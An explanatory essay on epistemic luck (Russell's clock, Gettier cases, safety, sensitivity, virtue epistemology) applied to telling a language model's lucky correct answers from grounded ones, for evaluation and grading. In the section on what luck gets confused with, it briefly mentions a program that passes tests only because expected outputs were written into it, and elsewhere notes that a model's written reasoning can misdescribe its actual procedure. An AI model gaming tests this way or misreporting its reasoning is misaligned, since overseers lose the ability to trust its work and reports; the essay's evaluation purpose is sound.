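# When a model is right by luck: telling grounded from accidental correct answers

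## What it means to be right by luck

An answer is right by luck when the method that produced it could easily have produced a wrong one. The idea comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. It also matters for testing AI language models, because many tests check only a model's final answer.

The usual example is a stopped clock. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, described someone who looks at one, thinks it is running, and happens to look when it shows the right time. The person has a true belief about the time but does not know the time. Had they looked ten minutes later, they would have formed a false belief in exactly the same way.

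A language model can be right by luck, as a stopped clock can. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's solution to a problem about moving a point in the plane. Each move reflects the point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Each move sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two moves return any point to where it was. Six moves therefore change nothing, and the correct answer is (−7, −1).

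The model reached that answer without using any of this. It tried to undo the process one application at a time, but it counted each of the three moves as a whole application, so after six moves it had undone the process twice instead of six times. Two and six are both even, so it still reached the right point. With five applications, the same mistake would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct starting point, (7, 3). For this point, the mistake gives the right answer only when the number of applications is a multiple of three.

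A *lucky correct answer* comes from a method that could easily have produced a false answer in a similar case. A *grounded correct answer* comes from a method that would also be right in similar cases and that responds to what makes the answer true. Philosophers usually define these terms for beliefs. They are defined here for answers, and nothing below depends on whether language models have beliefs.

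### Gettier's ten coins

Russell used his clock example only against the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, as Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. A natural fix is to require good reasons as well. On this "justified true belief" account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have justification for believing it. Edmund Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that this is still not enough.

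Gettier started from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q as a result, then they are also justified in believing Q.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. He believes his conclusion for good reasons and it is true, but it is true because of his own coins, which he has never counted.

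So a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Gettier did not argue that justification is unnecessary, and he did not offer a new definition of knowledge. This matters for marking answers because a correct conclusion backed by a reasonable argument can still be an accident.

The case works partly because Smith's conclusion is vaguer than the belief behind it. Smith thinks "the man who will get the job" is Jones, but it is Smith himself. Griffin retells a similar, older example from Russell, in which a man in 1912 correctly believes that the late prime minister's name began with B because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Detail can be lost in the same way when an exam question asks for less than the full result. Mang and colleagues describe a solver who gets a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus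 the denominator, which is 29 either way.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a person can know something despite a false step in their reasoning, and can also be right by luck without one. Suppose Smith is sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown and believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has evidence for both halves, but the evidence about the Ford is misleading. Smith still knows that the whole statement is true, because Brown is right there. For the second case, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined a man who expects a match to light when he strikes it, because that brand always has before. This match is defective and friction could never light it, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it as he strikes. All his evidence was true, and he was still right by luck. Checking someone's reasoning for errors is therefore different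 from checking whether they were right by luck, although errors and luck often occur together.

### Harmless luck and veritic luck

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see the face but still knows who the robber is. The philosopher Mylan Engel calls luck in having the evidence *evidential luck*. He contrasts it with *veritic luck*, which is luck in being right given the evidence one has. Smith and the person looking at the clock both have veritic luck, and Engel holds that only this kind rules out knowledge.

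The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers a dissent from Hamid Vahid, who argues that evidential luck destroys knowledge too when a person could easily have lacked justification for the belief. But the teller could easily have been looking down at the cash drawer, so Vahid's rule seems to imply that the teller does not know who the robber is, which is hard to accept. Engel's distinction seems right for models. If a search tool happens to return the one document that settles a question, and the model reads the answer from it correctly, the luck comes before the model starts to answer.

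Veritic luck comes in two forms, which the philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls intervening and environmental. Roderick Chisholm's sheep is the standard example of the intervening kind. You see what looks like a sheep in a field and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. You are looking at a hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind it. Your judgment was wrong, but an unrelated fact made your conclusion true. The miscounted reflections are another example, since the model made a mistake and the problem happened to have a feature that cancelled it.

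Environmental luck is less obvious. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a man named Henry who drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know about them. He happens to look at a real barn and concludes that it is a barn. His eyes work and he is looking at the right object, but he would have been mistaken if he had looked at almost any other "barn" nearby.

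Almost everyone agrees that you do not know about the sheep, but opinions about Henry are more divided. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that our idea of knowledge combines two separate requirements, that it exclude luck and that it come from ability. Opinions about Henry may be divided because he used a real ability but was still lucky.

A model can be in Henry's position. Suppose it answers questions about drug doses by recalling the standard adult dose, and it is asked about an ordinary adult. It recalls the dose properly and its answer is correct. If the neighbouring questions concern patients with kidney failure, who need a lower dose, the same method will give wrong answers. It is debatable whether the first answer counts as "knowledge", but it is lucky under the definition above, and a hospital would want to know about it. The main proposals for ruling out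 such luck are *safety*, roughly that the method could not easily have led to a false answer, and *sensitivity*, that the method would not have given this answer had it been false.

### How a model produces an answer, and how graders score it

A language model writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

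A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. With two candidates whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one comes up about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

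This randomness is different from luck. A stopped clock can be right by luck, yet it involves no randomness. Similarly, a model at temperature zero can make the same miscount on every run and reach the correct answer by accident each time. A model at temperature 1 may word its solution differently on each run but still use a dependable method in all of them.

Many models write out reasoning in a *chain of thought* before giving the final answer. Since the model computes each new token from all the text so far, it can use intermediate results it has already written, but the final answer may not depend on them. Mang and colleagues made their model skip the reasoning and give only final answers, and collected 64 high-probability candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Appearing among 64 candidates is a much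 weaker result than being the model's answer. Still, these were mostly competition problems with a wide range of possible answers, so the model evidently had some access to the answers without written steps.

*Outcome grading* scores an output only by whether its final answer is correct. It takes little effort, and for mathematics a program can often do it by comparing the answer with a stored one. *Process grading* scores whatever steps are visible. The grader may be a human expert or another model, and may mark each step separately or the solution as a whole. Mang and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to mark whole solutions from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme written for each problem. A competent process grader would take marks off the solution with the miscounted reflections, which gets full marks from an outcome grader.

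Graders are also used in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. In the basic version that Mang and colleagues used for comparison, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The model that miscounted the reflections was trained this way.

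### What luck gets confused with

Sometimes a faulty grader marks a wrong answer right. If the answer key contains a typing error that happens to match the model's mistake, the model gets the mark by luck, but its answer is false. "False positive" would be a natural name for a wrong answer that passes, but Mang and colleagues use it for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, which makes the two cases easy to confuse. Computer code can be hard to place in either category. A program may pass its tests only because someone wrote the expected outputs into it. Each output is correct, but if the task was to write a program that works in general, the program is wrong and the tests were too weak to reveal it.

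Low confidence doesn't mean that a correct answer was lucky. A model that works through a long calculation properly but reports being only 55% sure of the result is underconfident, and its answer may still be well grounded. Smith had good reason to be confident, yet he was right by luck. Confidence is useful evidence about guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options should report about 25%, but it can't establish whether a particular answer was lucky.

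The hardest case to separate from luck is the *unsound correct solution*, where the final answer is correct but the written reasoning contains a substantive error or gap. The miscounted reflections are one example. Mang and colleagues also print a second solution to the same problem, from a model they trained with process grading. It shows that two applications cancel, so six do as well, and gives (−7, −1). It then lists the intermediate points as a check, but one is written as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). They count this solution as flawed too, which is strictly correct. But the answer didn't depend on the check, and the argument before it would work for any number of applications. The solution is therefore unsound but not lucky, much like the case of Smith in the café with one bad piece of evidence and one good one.

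A model can also act well and explain itself badly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers and the settings used to train machine-learning systems. Where the available measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, the models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason for them. Their rate of successful action exceeded their rate of correct explanation by 31 percentage points. Chacón Sartori connects this with epistemic luck, and some of these successes may well have been lucky, but a wrong explanation alone is weak evidence of luck. Plenty of people can ride a bicycle but would wrongly explain how they stay upright, and a model may likewise have learned a reliable rule of thumb that it describes incorrectly.

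Both solutions to the reflection problem contain a mistake and still reach (−7, −1). Only one of them would have failed if the problem had said five instead of six. Because they give the same answer, finding out which one requires evidence beyond the answer itself.

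## Safety, sensitivity and ability: the conditions proposed

Someone who checks the time at noon on a clock that stopped at twelve would have believed it was noon even if it hadn't been. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a condition on knowledge, called sensitivity, that rules out such beliefs. Many later philosophers preferred safety, and others put the person's ability first.

### Sensitivity and adherence

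Philosophers judge what would have happened if a belief had been false by comparing *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. Some are closer to ours than others because less would have to change to reach them. A belief is sensitive if the person does not hold it in the closest world where it is false. Suppose you look out of the window and see a tree in your garden. In the closest world without the tree, nobody planted one, so you see grass and don't believe there is a tree. Worlds where there is no tree but a scientist makes you hallucinate one are much further away, so they don't affect whether your belief is sensitive.

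Nozick counted only beliefs formed by the method the person actually used, in order to handle another example. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. Intuitively, she still knows he is well, because she can see him. Her false belief in that case would have come from her relatives' word rather than from seeing him, so it doesn't count against what she knows by sight.

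Nozick added a companion condition, *adherence*: if the proposition were true, the person would believe it. When someone has a true belief, the actual world already fits this description, so Nozick also applied the condition to a range of nearby worlds. Let B(P) mean that the person believes P, let ¬ mean "not", and let A □→ C mean that if A were the case, C would be the case. Leaving out the method, the two conditions are:

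- Sensitivity: ¬P □→ ¬B(P)
- Adherence: P □→ B(P)

Few philosophers defend adherence. A medical test that never gives a false positive but misses a third of real cases fails the condition, yet a positive result from that test seems good enough for knowledge. Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, sets adherence aside but defends sensitivity. He argues that a true belief is not accidental when it responds to the part of the world it is about. This responsiveness is hard to define directly. Sensitivity is a convenient stand-in because it is defined by what would have happened if things had been different, and philosophers have a fairly clear theory of that.

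### What sensitivity costs

Sensitivity conflicts with *closure*, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that a second thing follows from it, you also know the second. You know that you have hands, and this belief is sensitive because you would have noticed if you had lost them. If you have hands, it follows that you are not a handless brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. But if you were such a brain, you would still believe that you weren't, so that belief is not sensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick accepted this result and denied that closure always holds. This let him agree with sceptics that nobody can know they aren't in a vat, while insisting that people know plenty of ordinary things.

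The problem also arises outside vat cases. Topey considers the belief "I don't falsely believe that I have hands". If it were false, you would believe you had hands when you didn't, and you would presumably also believe that you weren't wrong about it. The belief is therefore not sensitive, but anyone who knows that they have hands can surely know this too. Topey explains that your hands cause you to believe you have them, and your grounds for that belief are also grounds for thinking you aren't mistaken about it. So a belief that isn't sensitive can still respond to the facts through its connection with another belief.

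Sensitivity also has trouble with predictions based on experience. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute to the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so a few moments later he believes the bag is in the basement, and it is. Most people would say he knows this, but he would still have believed it if the bag had snagged on the way down.

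Whether Ernie's belief counts as sensitive depends on how the condition mentions his method, as Zhao (2025) shows in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*. Suppose we consider the closest world where the bag is not in the basement *and* Ernie uses the same method. His method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so in that world the bag must snag, and he wrongly believes it is in the basement. His belief is therefore not sensitive. We could instead consider the closest world where the bag is not in the basement, whatever Ernie does there, and check only that he doesn't hold the belief by his original method. That might be a world where the chute is closed for maintenance and he never drops the bag, in which case his belief counts as sensitive.

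Zhao illustrates a problem with the more lenient version by changing the grandmother story so that her eyesight is too poor to tell a sick person from a healthy one. When she sees her grandson and believes that he is well, she is right by luck. She passes the lenient version only because her family would have kept him away if he had been ill, so she would not have formed the belief by looking. Zhao concludes that neither version handles every case.

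The stricter version is a better test of whether a method is good, because it depends on what the method would do if the belief were false. But it also rules out much of what people think they know about the future. Some of its supporters accept this and say that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very likely* in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, since people ordinarily say they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it very likely will.

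### Three versions of safety

Sosa proposed in 1999 that the condition should run in the other direction, so that if the person were to believe P, P would be true (B(P) □→ P). Ernie passes as long as worlds where the bag snags are remote. Your belief that you aren't a brain in a vat also passes, as long as there are no nearby worlds in which you are one. Closure therefore survives in this case, and you can know both that you have hands and that you aren't in a vat.

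Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, even though "if B then P" and "if not P then not B" are usually equivalent, because the equivalence can fail for claims about what would happen. In the philosopher David Lewis's example, Olga went to a party and would have gone whether or not Boris did, but Boris stayed away to avoid her. It's true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away. He would have been glad to go without her.

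A thermometer example from Goldman shows that a belief can be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different and she uses the thermometer, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her actual belief is sensitive. In other close worlds, nobody distracts her, the thermometer is wrong, and she believes it. Her belief is therefore not safe, and it seems clear that she doesn't know her temperature. The sensitivity condition gives the wrong result because it depends only on the closest world where the belief is false, and something irrelevant may happen there.

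For a belief to be safe, Sosa requires it to be true in *all* close worlds where the person holds it on the same basis. If we considered only the closest world in which the person holds the belief, every true belief would be safe, because that world is the actual one.

Timothy Williamson's version of the safety condition, from 2000, says that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He counts cases as similar even when the method or the belief is slightly different. Someone who looks at a tree and correctly guesses its height to the nearest inch doesn't know its height, because they could easily have made the same guess about a tree an inch taller. Williamson doesn't offer this as a test for knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we judge which cases are similar enough partly by judging who knows what, so we can't settle either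 question independently of the other.

Williamson also argues that safety makes sense even if the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is not safe from falling, because its starting position could easily have been slightly different.

Pritchard's version is graded. He observes that you are lucky if a sniper's bullet misses you by a metre, and luckier if it misses by a centimetre, because the world in which it hits you is closer. He therefore allows no false beliefs in very close worlds but tolerates a few in worlds somewhat further away. Suppose a careful meter reader would misread a gas dial only under an unusual reflection, which is possible but not very close to happening. On Pritchard's version, the meter reader can know what the dial shows. If worlds with that reflection count as close at all, Sosa's and Williamson's versions imply that the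 meter reader doesn't know.

### Beliefs that could not have been false

Suppose you flip a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, without working out either. The coin picks the multiplication, which is correct (the division gives about 47.8), so you are right by luck. But 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible world, so there is no world in which you believe it and are wrong, and your belief is safe in Sosa's sense. Sensitivity can't identify the luck either, because it concerns what you would have believed if the equation had been false, and it couldn't have been. Nozick limited his condition to propositions that could have been false.

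The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) describes Gullible Joe, who takes a hallucinogenic drug and comes to believe that objects contract when they move. Relativity implies that they do. A world in which they don't would need different laws of physics, so it isn't nearby, and Joe's belief is safe. Henry's belief about the barn can raise the same difficulty. If he points and thinks "that is a barn", his belief is about one particular building, which could hardly have failed to be a barn.

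The usual repair is to hold the method fixed and let the belief change. Williamson and Pritchard both count false beliefs in *other* propositions that the same method could easily have produced. The coin could easily have led you to believe the false division, and Henry could easily have pointed at a fake and thought "that is a barn". The reflection problem needs the same repair because, given the moves it describes, the point could only have started at (−7, −1). The false answer that the model's method would have produced for five moves shows that the model was right by luck.

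It is debatable how many other propositions should count. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, counts every belief that the method could easily have produced, however different its subject. He imagines Emma, who believes whatever she reads on cards drawn from a drum. Every card about mathematics is true and every other card is false. If Emma draws a mathematical card and only similar beliefs count, her belief is safe, even though she could just as easily have drawn a false card. Grundmann's condition correctly classes her belief as unsafe, but he admits that it may be too strict. Suppose you can see a cup on the table, and someone might easily have left a fake spoon beside it. Your eyesight could then easily have given you a false belief about a spoon, so on this condition you wouldn't know that there is a cup.

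Collin argues that no repair of this kind can fully succeed. He gives Gullible Joe a novelty 8-ball that displays only identity statements that could not have been false, such as "water is H₂O". Joe knows nothing about where the ball came from and believes whatever it displays. If the ball could not easily have displayed anything else, Joe could not easily have formed a false belief of any sort. But he still seems to be right by luck.

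Collin thinks these conditions use the wrong kind of possibility. They consider ways the world *might have been*, and he proposes considering ways the world *might be* for all the person can tell, which philosophers call epistemic possibilities. Water could not have been anything but H₂O, but for all Joe can tell, it might turn out to be something else while the ball goes on displaying the same message, in which case his belief would be false. Topey similarly suggests that people considering whether their own beliefs are lucky should take into account every scenario they can't definitively rule out by reasoning alone.

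This proposal explains why Joe seems lucky, but it makes luck depend on what he is in a position to know. Someone who had built the ball and checked every message could rely on it without luck. The usual repair settles only whether the ball is dependable, which is a separate question from whether Joe has any right to trust it.

### Success through ability

Safety and sensitivity describe a pattern of true and false beliefs across possible worlds, but not what produces it. *Virtue epistemologists* think that what produces the pattern matters most, and that knowledge is success that comes from a person's ability, as a good shot comes from an archer's skill.

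In Sosa's version, a belief is *accurate* if it is true, *adroit* if it comes from competence, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. An archer may shoot skilfully but hit the target by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. John Greco similarly holds that a person who knows something deserves credit for being right. This explains the case of the sheep, in which you have good eyesight but your belief is true because of an animal you can't see.

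Henry's case is harder to explain this way. He looks at a real barn and recognises it as one, so his success seems to come from his ability. Pritchard compares him to an archer who hits a target, unaware that invisible barriers protect every other target in the field. The archer was lucky to choose the unprotected target, but the shot still succeeded through skill. If Henry's belief is a success of the same kind and he still doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, then success through ability is not enough for knowledge.

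Pritchard argues that safety isn't enough either. He imagines Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer. Its reading fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches it. Temp's beliefs could not easily be false, but his ability to read thermometers has nothing to do with why he is right, since the room is responding to the thermometer when the thermometer should be responding to the room. Pritchard therefore requires both safety and ability. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* calls this kind of position "modest" because it treats a condition that excludes luck as necessary for knowledge, but not as sufficient when added to true belief.

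Pritchard's argument depends on Henry not knowing, but Grundmann cites an experimental study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann suggesting that most professional epistemologists don't share the textbook verdict on the case. Sosa himself no longer treats safety as a requirement for knowledge. In his example, Kyle sees a red surface in white light. A joker controls both the surface and the lamp, and might just as easily have shown him a white surface in red light. Kyle's belief that the surface is red could easily have been false, but Sosa thinks Kyle knows it, at least in a basic sense, because he uses his colour vision competently in good light. If Sosa is right about Kyle, and Henry's case is similar, then Pritchard has no reason to add safety to ability, though Temp's case would still show that safety can't replace ability.

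### Knowing that a ticket has lost

Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with millions of tickets. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You believe your ticket has lost because it was so unlikely to win, and you are right. Most philosophers think you don't *know* it has lost. But if you read the result in a newspaper, you do know, even though the chance of a misprint may be higher than your chance of having won.

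Sensitivity explains this easily. If your ticket had won, you would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, but you would have seen the winning number if you had been reading the newspaper.

Defenders of safety have to say that a winning ticket was a close possibility even though it was extremely unlikely. Pritchard argues that it was close because only a few balls had to fall differently. A newspaper has editors and checks, so a lot would have to go wrong for it to print the wrong number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a misprint might need only one small fault in a machine, whereas a win needs seven particular balls to be drawn. If closeness depends on how much would have to change, the win isn't obviously closer than the misprint.

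Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, also separates safety from probability, arguing from the ordinary sense of "safe". If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y, and by anyone else, you are safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up. A thousand independent predictions that are each 99.9% likely to be true have only about a 37% chance of all being true. Williamson concludes that being safe means there is no close case in which the bad thing happens. On this view, a person can know each of a thousand things, competently put them together, and know the whole list, even if the list was always likely to contain a mistake. Critics such as John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio find this hard to accept, since a likely mistake seems like one that could easily happen.

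If lottery beliefs are unsafe because a different draw is a close possibility, it should matter how the draw works. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, imagines a lottery in which no other result is a close possibility. A federation of planets holds one draw every five thousand years, and each planet spends nearly all that time choosing one digit of the winning number. One planet grows fungus on enclosed platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch happens to look like a numeral. Annie correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. For it to have won, a vast number of these processes would have had to turn out differently. Her belief is therefore safe, but she seems no closer to knowing that her ticket has lost than any other ticket holder.

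Ochoa argues against counting the world where Annie wins as close by comparing her lottery belief with an ordinary one. Annie knows that her ticket is beside a box in a secret drawer. She would have been wrong if her boyfriend had found the drawer and swapped the ticket for a copy, but that is a tiny change compared with the different result on every planet that her winning would require. So if the world where she wins is close enough to make her lottery belief unsafe, the world with the swap must be close enough to make her belief about the drawer unsafe too.

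Counting other beliefs that the same reasoning could have produced doesn't help much. Annie might easily have held the winning ticket and wrongly believed that it had lost, so Ochoa adds that each ticket number comes from a family's genetic code, which makes her holding a different ticket a remote possibility too. Counting other people who might have reasoned as Annie did doesn't help either, because Ochoa supposes that the winner, for lasting genetic reasons, cannot reason in this way. Ochoa concludes that either being right by luck is not the same as having an unsafe true belief, or lottery beliefs fail to be knowledge for a reason other than luck, such as poor justification.

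The example is extravagant, but it has force because Annie's reasoning is ordinary. A defender of safety could say that Annie knows she has lost, but would then have to explain why reasoning from the odds gives her knowledge when it doesn't give other ticket holders any. The sensitivity condition easily excludes her belief, because she would still have believed she had lost if she had won. Her belief is safe because the result is stable, not because the belief is connected to it. Topey makes the general point that when something is true in every nearby world, a belief in it is safe however it was formed.

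### A match that lights for the wrong reason

Skyrms's match example separates the three conditions in another way. A person expects a defective match to light, and it does, but only because of a burst of radiation. The radiation was a fluke, so there are close worlds where the match stays unlit and the expectation is false. The expectation therefore fails the safety condition, which correctly excludes it as knowledge.

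The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which friction lights the match in every close world except the actual one, where a burst of radiation lights it. The expectation is true in all close worlds, so it is safe. But the person is still right by luck, because they expected the match to light when struck and it lit for a different reason. A defender of safety could insist that only worlds with the same strange burst of radiation are close. The expectation is true in those worlds too, so the defender would have to accept that the person knew the match would light, which is the verdict that made the case look like a problem.

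The expectation is not sensitive in either version, because the person would have expected the match to light even if it was going to fail. But the same is true of someone striking an ordinary match, who presumably does know that it will light, so sensitivity rules out both expectations. Aptness does better, since the ordinary prediction is right because the person has learned how such matches behave when struck, while the lucky one is right because of the radiation.

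### Saving safety by describing the method

Several philosophers have tried to show that people can know things even when their beliefs are unsafe. Christoph Kelp imagines a demon who wants Bertrand Russell to believe that it is 8:22. If Russell had come downstairs at any other time, the demon would have stopped his grandfather clock at 8:22. Russell happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing and Russell reads the correct time from a working clock. He seems to know the time, although he could easily have been wrong.

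Grundmann replies that such cases depend on describing the method too narrowly. Russell is relying on a *working* clock. If we hold that fixed, the worlds where the demon stops the clock involve a different method and no longer count, even though Russell couldn't tell the difference. His method could easily have misled him only if we describe it as reading the clock, whether or not it works. Grundmann treats Kyle the same way, by holding the white light fixed.

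This reply could make too many beliefs count as safe. Suppose a clock works for only one minute a day, and you happen to look during that minute. If your method were "relying on a clock while it is working", your belief would be safe. Grundmann rejects this description because your method depends partly on what you intend, and people intend to rely on clocks that work all day. Similarly, holding fixed the fact that Henry is looking at a real barn would make his belief safe. Grundmann answers that a method can include working instruments and good viewing conditions, but not the object someone is looking at.

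These rules are reasonable and handle the best-known counterexamples. But they leave a lot of room to describe the method in whatever way gives the verdict one already wanted. Sosa, for instance, seems to see no important difference between Kyle's lamp and Henry's barns. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the *generality problem*, and it also arises for a language model's methods.

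### Piller's objection

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) argues, without relying on counterexamples, that a person who wants the truth has no reason to care about safety. Suppose you wake up on the day you are getting married at nine, and your watch shows ten to nine. You badly want to know the time, so you shout to a passer-by to check. But you wish it were an hour earlier, so you don't want your belief that it is ten to nine to be true, and you certainly don't want it to be true in nearby worlds as well.

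Piller compares wanting the truth to wanting comfortable shoes. You look for shoes that fit your feet rather than changing your feet to fit the shoes, and you likewise want your beliefs to fit the world. If you believe that someone in your department owns a Ford, you can make this true by buying one, but that doesn't make you any better at finding things out. Safety starts from a particular belief and requires the world to match it, which Piller thinks is the wrong way round. Temp's helper also makes the world match the belief.

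According to Piller, people should want to be *safe from error*, which is a feature of a person and not of a belief. You are safe from error about something if you would not easily get it wrong, whichever way it turned out. Suppose someone calls every brown sock brown, but also calls half of the black ones brown. Whenever they say "black" they are right, so that belief is safe in Sosa's sense, but they are still bad at telling what colour socks are.

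This is a good objection to Sosa's version, but it has less force against the versions that count other beliefs formed by the same method. Those versions would also count the times when the person wrongly says "brown", so they come close to what Piller wants. Piller also argues from the point of view of someone trying to find something out, which differs from that of someone who receives an answer from somebody else. A patient with a positive test result, for example, wants to know how likely it is that a positive result from this test is wrong.

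## Applying the conditions to a model's answer

Before testing whether a model's answer was lucky, an assessor has to decide what the answer is, what method produced it, and which other cases are similar enough to matter. Each decision can change the verdict, so it is best to make all three before the model's results on the other cases can influence them.

### What counts as the answer

When a model picks option C in a multiple-choice test, an assessor could treat either the letter C or the statement beside it as the model's answer. If the assessor shuffles the options so that the same statement appears beside A, a model that picks C again has given the same letter but chosen a different statement. For most purposes it is better to treat the statement as the answer, because only a statement can be true or false.

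Wording causes a similar problem. Researchers often test whether a model "knows" a fact by having it complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete this with "Berlin" but put "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". The answer may still be dependable if we count it as only the word that completes the first sentence. But if we count it as the claim that Berlin is the capital, the model gave a false answer to the same question when the wording changed, which is some reason to think "Berlin" was lucky.

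The assessor also has to decide how to treat cases where the model gives no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a car coming down the road but could easily have been looking at a squirrel in a tree instead. They would then have had no belief about the car, rather than a false one, so their actual belief is still safe. In the same way, a model that often says "I don't know" in similar cases may not be very useful, but only wrong answers in those cases would make its correct answers lucky.

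### What counts as the method

Suppose someone asks a model whether 1996 was a leap year. The model divides 1996 by four, finds no remainder, and correctly answers yes. But in the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The model's rule therefore works for 2000 but gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100.

Whether the answer about 1996 was safe depends on how we describe the method, and three different descriptions fit what happened. If the method was "dividing the year by four", it could have produced a false answer about 1900. If it was "dividing the year by four, for years from 1901 to 2099", it never gives a false answer, so the answer about 1996 was safe. If it was "asking this model", it includes every mistake the model makes, so hardly any of the model's answers are safe.

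This is the generality problem again. It first arose for *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a pencil on a desk. You look at the pencil from close up, then walk backwards until it is only a blur and anything you believe about it is a guess. If "looking at the pencil" is the same method at every distance, you didn't know there was a pencil even when you stood beside it, because you could easily have looked from far away and taken it for a pen. But you clearly did know, so looking from close up has to count as a different method.

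Williamson draws these distinctions very finely. If one person always wears her wedding ring and another doesn't, he counts looking at the first person's ring and looking at the second's as different ways of finding out whether someone is married. But without some limit on how finely we draw these distinctions, almost every correct answer would count as safe, as with the clock that works for one minute a day.

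A reasonable rule is to include a limit in the description of a method only if the method depends on that limit. Judging the pencil from close up depends on fine detail that isn't visible from across the room, so the distance is part of the method. But the model would have divided 1900 in the same way as a year between 1901 and 2099, so that range is not part of its method. It would be if the model first checked whether the year ended in 00 and used a different rule for those years.

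This rule exists because an assessor usually wants to know how the model will answer other questions, and the model will use the same procedure wherever something triggers it. The same reasoning applies to prompts and tools. If users will have a calculator connected to the model, the assessor should test it with one. If the test prompt contains a hint that users won't think to give, the assessor should remove it, because success with the hint comes from a method that won't be used in practice.

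The assessor often doesn't know which procedure the model used, and the model's written reasoning can misdescribe it. People can also be wrong about how they formed a belief, which is why Pritchard rejects Nozick's view that if two methods differ, the person using them must be able to tell the difference. When the procedure is unknown, the assessor can describe the method as this model answering a stated type of question with this prompt and these tools. This test is weaker, because the model might use a sound procedure for half the questions of that type and a bad one for the other half, and the overall result wouldn't show which one produced a particular answer.

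### Which cases are near

The division rule gives the wrong answer for 1900. A payroll program that handles only current dates will never need to check that year, but a genealogist working with old parish records easily might. The same model could give both the same correct answer about 1996 by the same method, and the answer would be safe for the payroll program but not for the genealogist.

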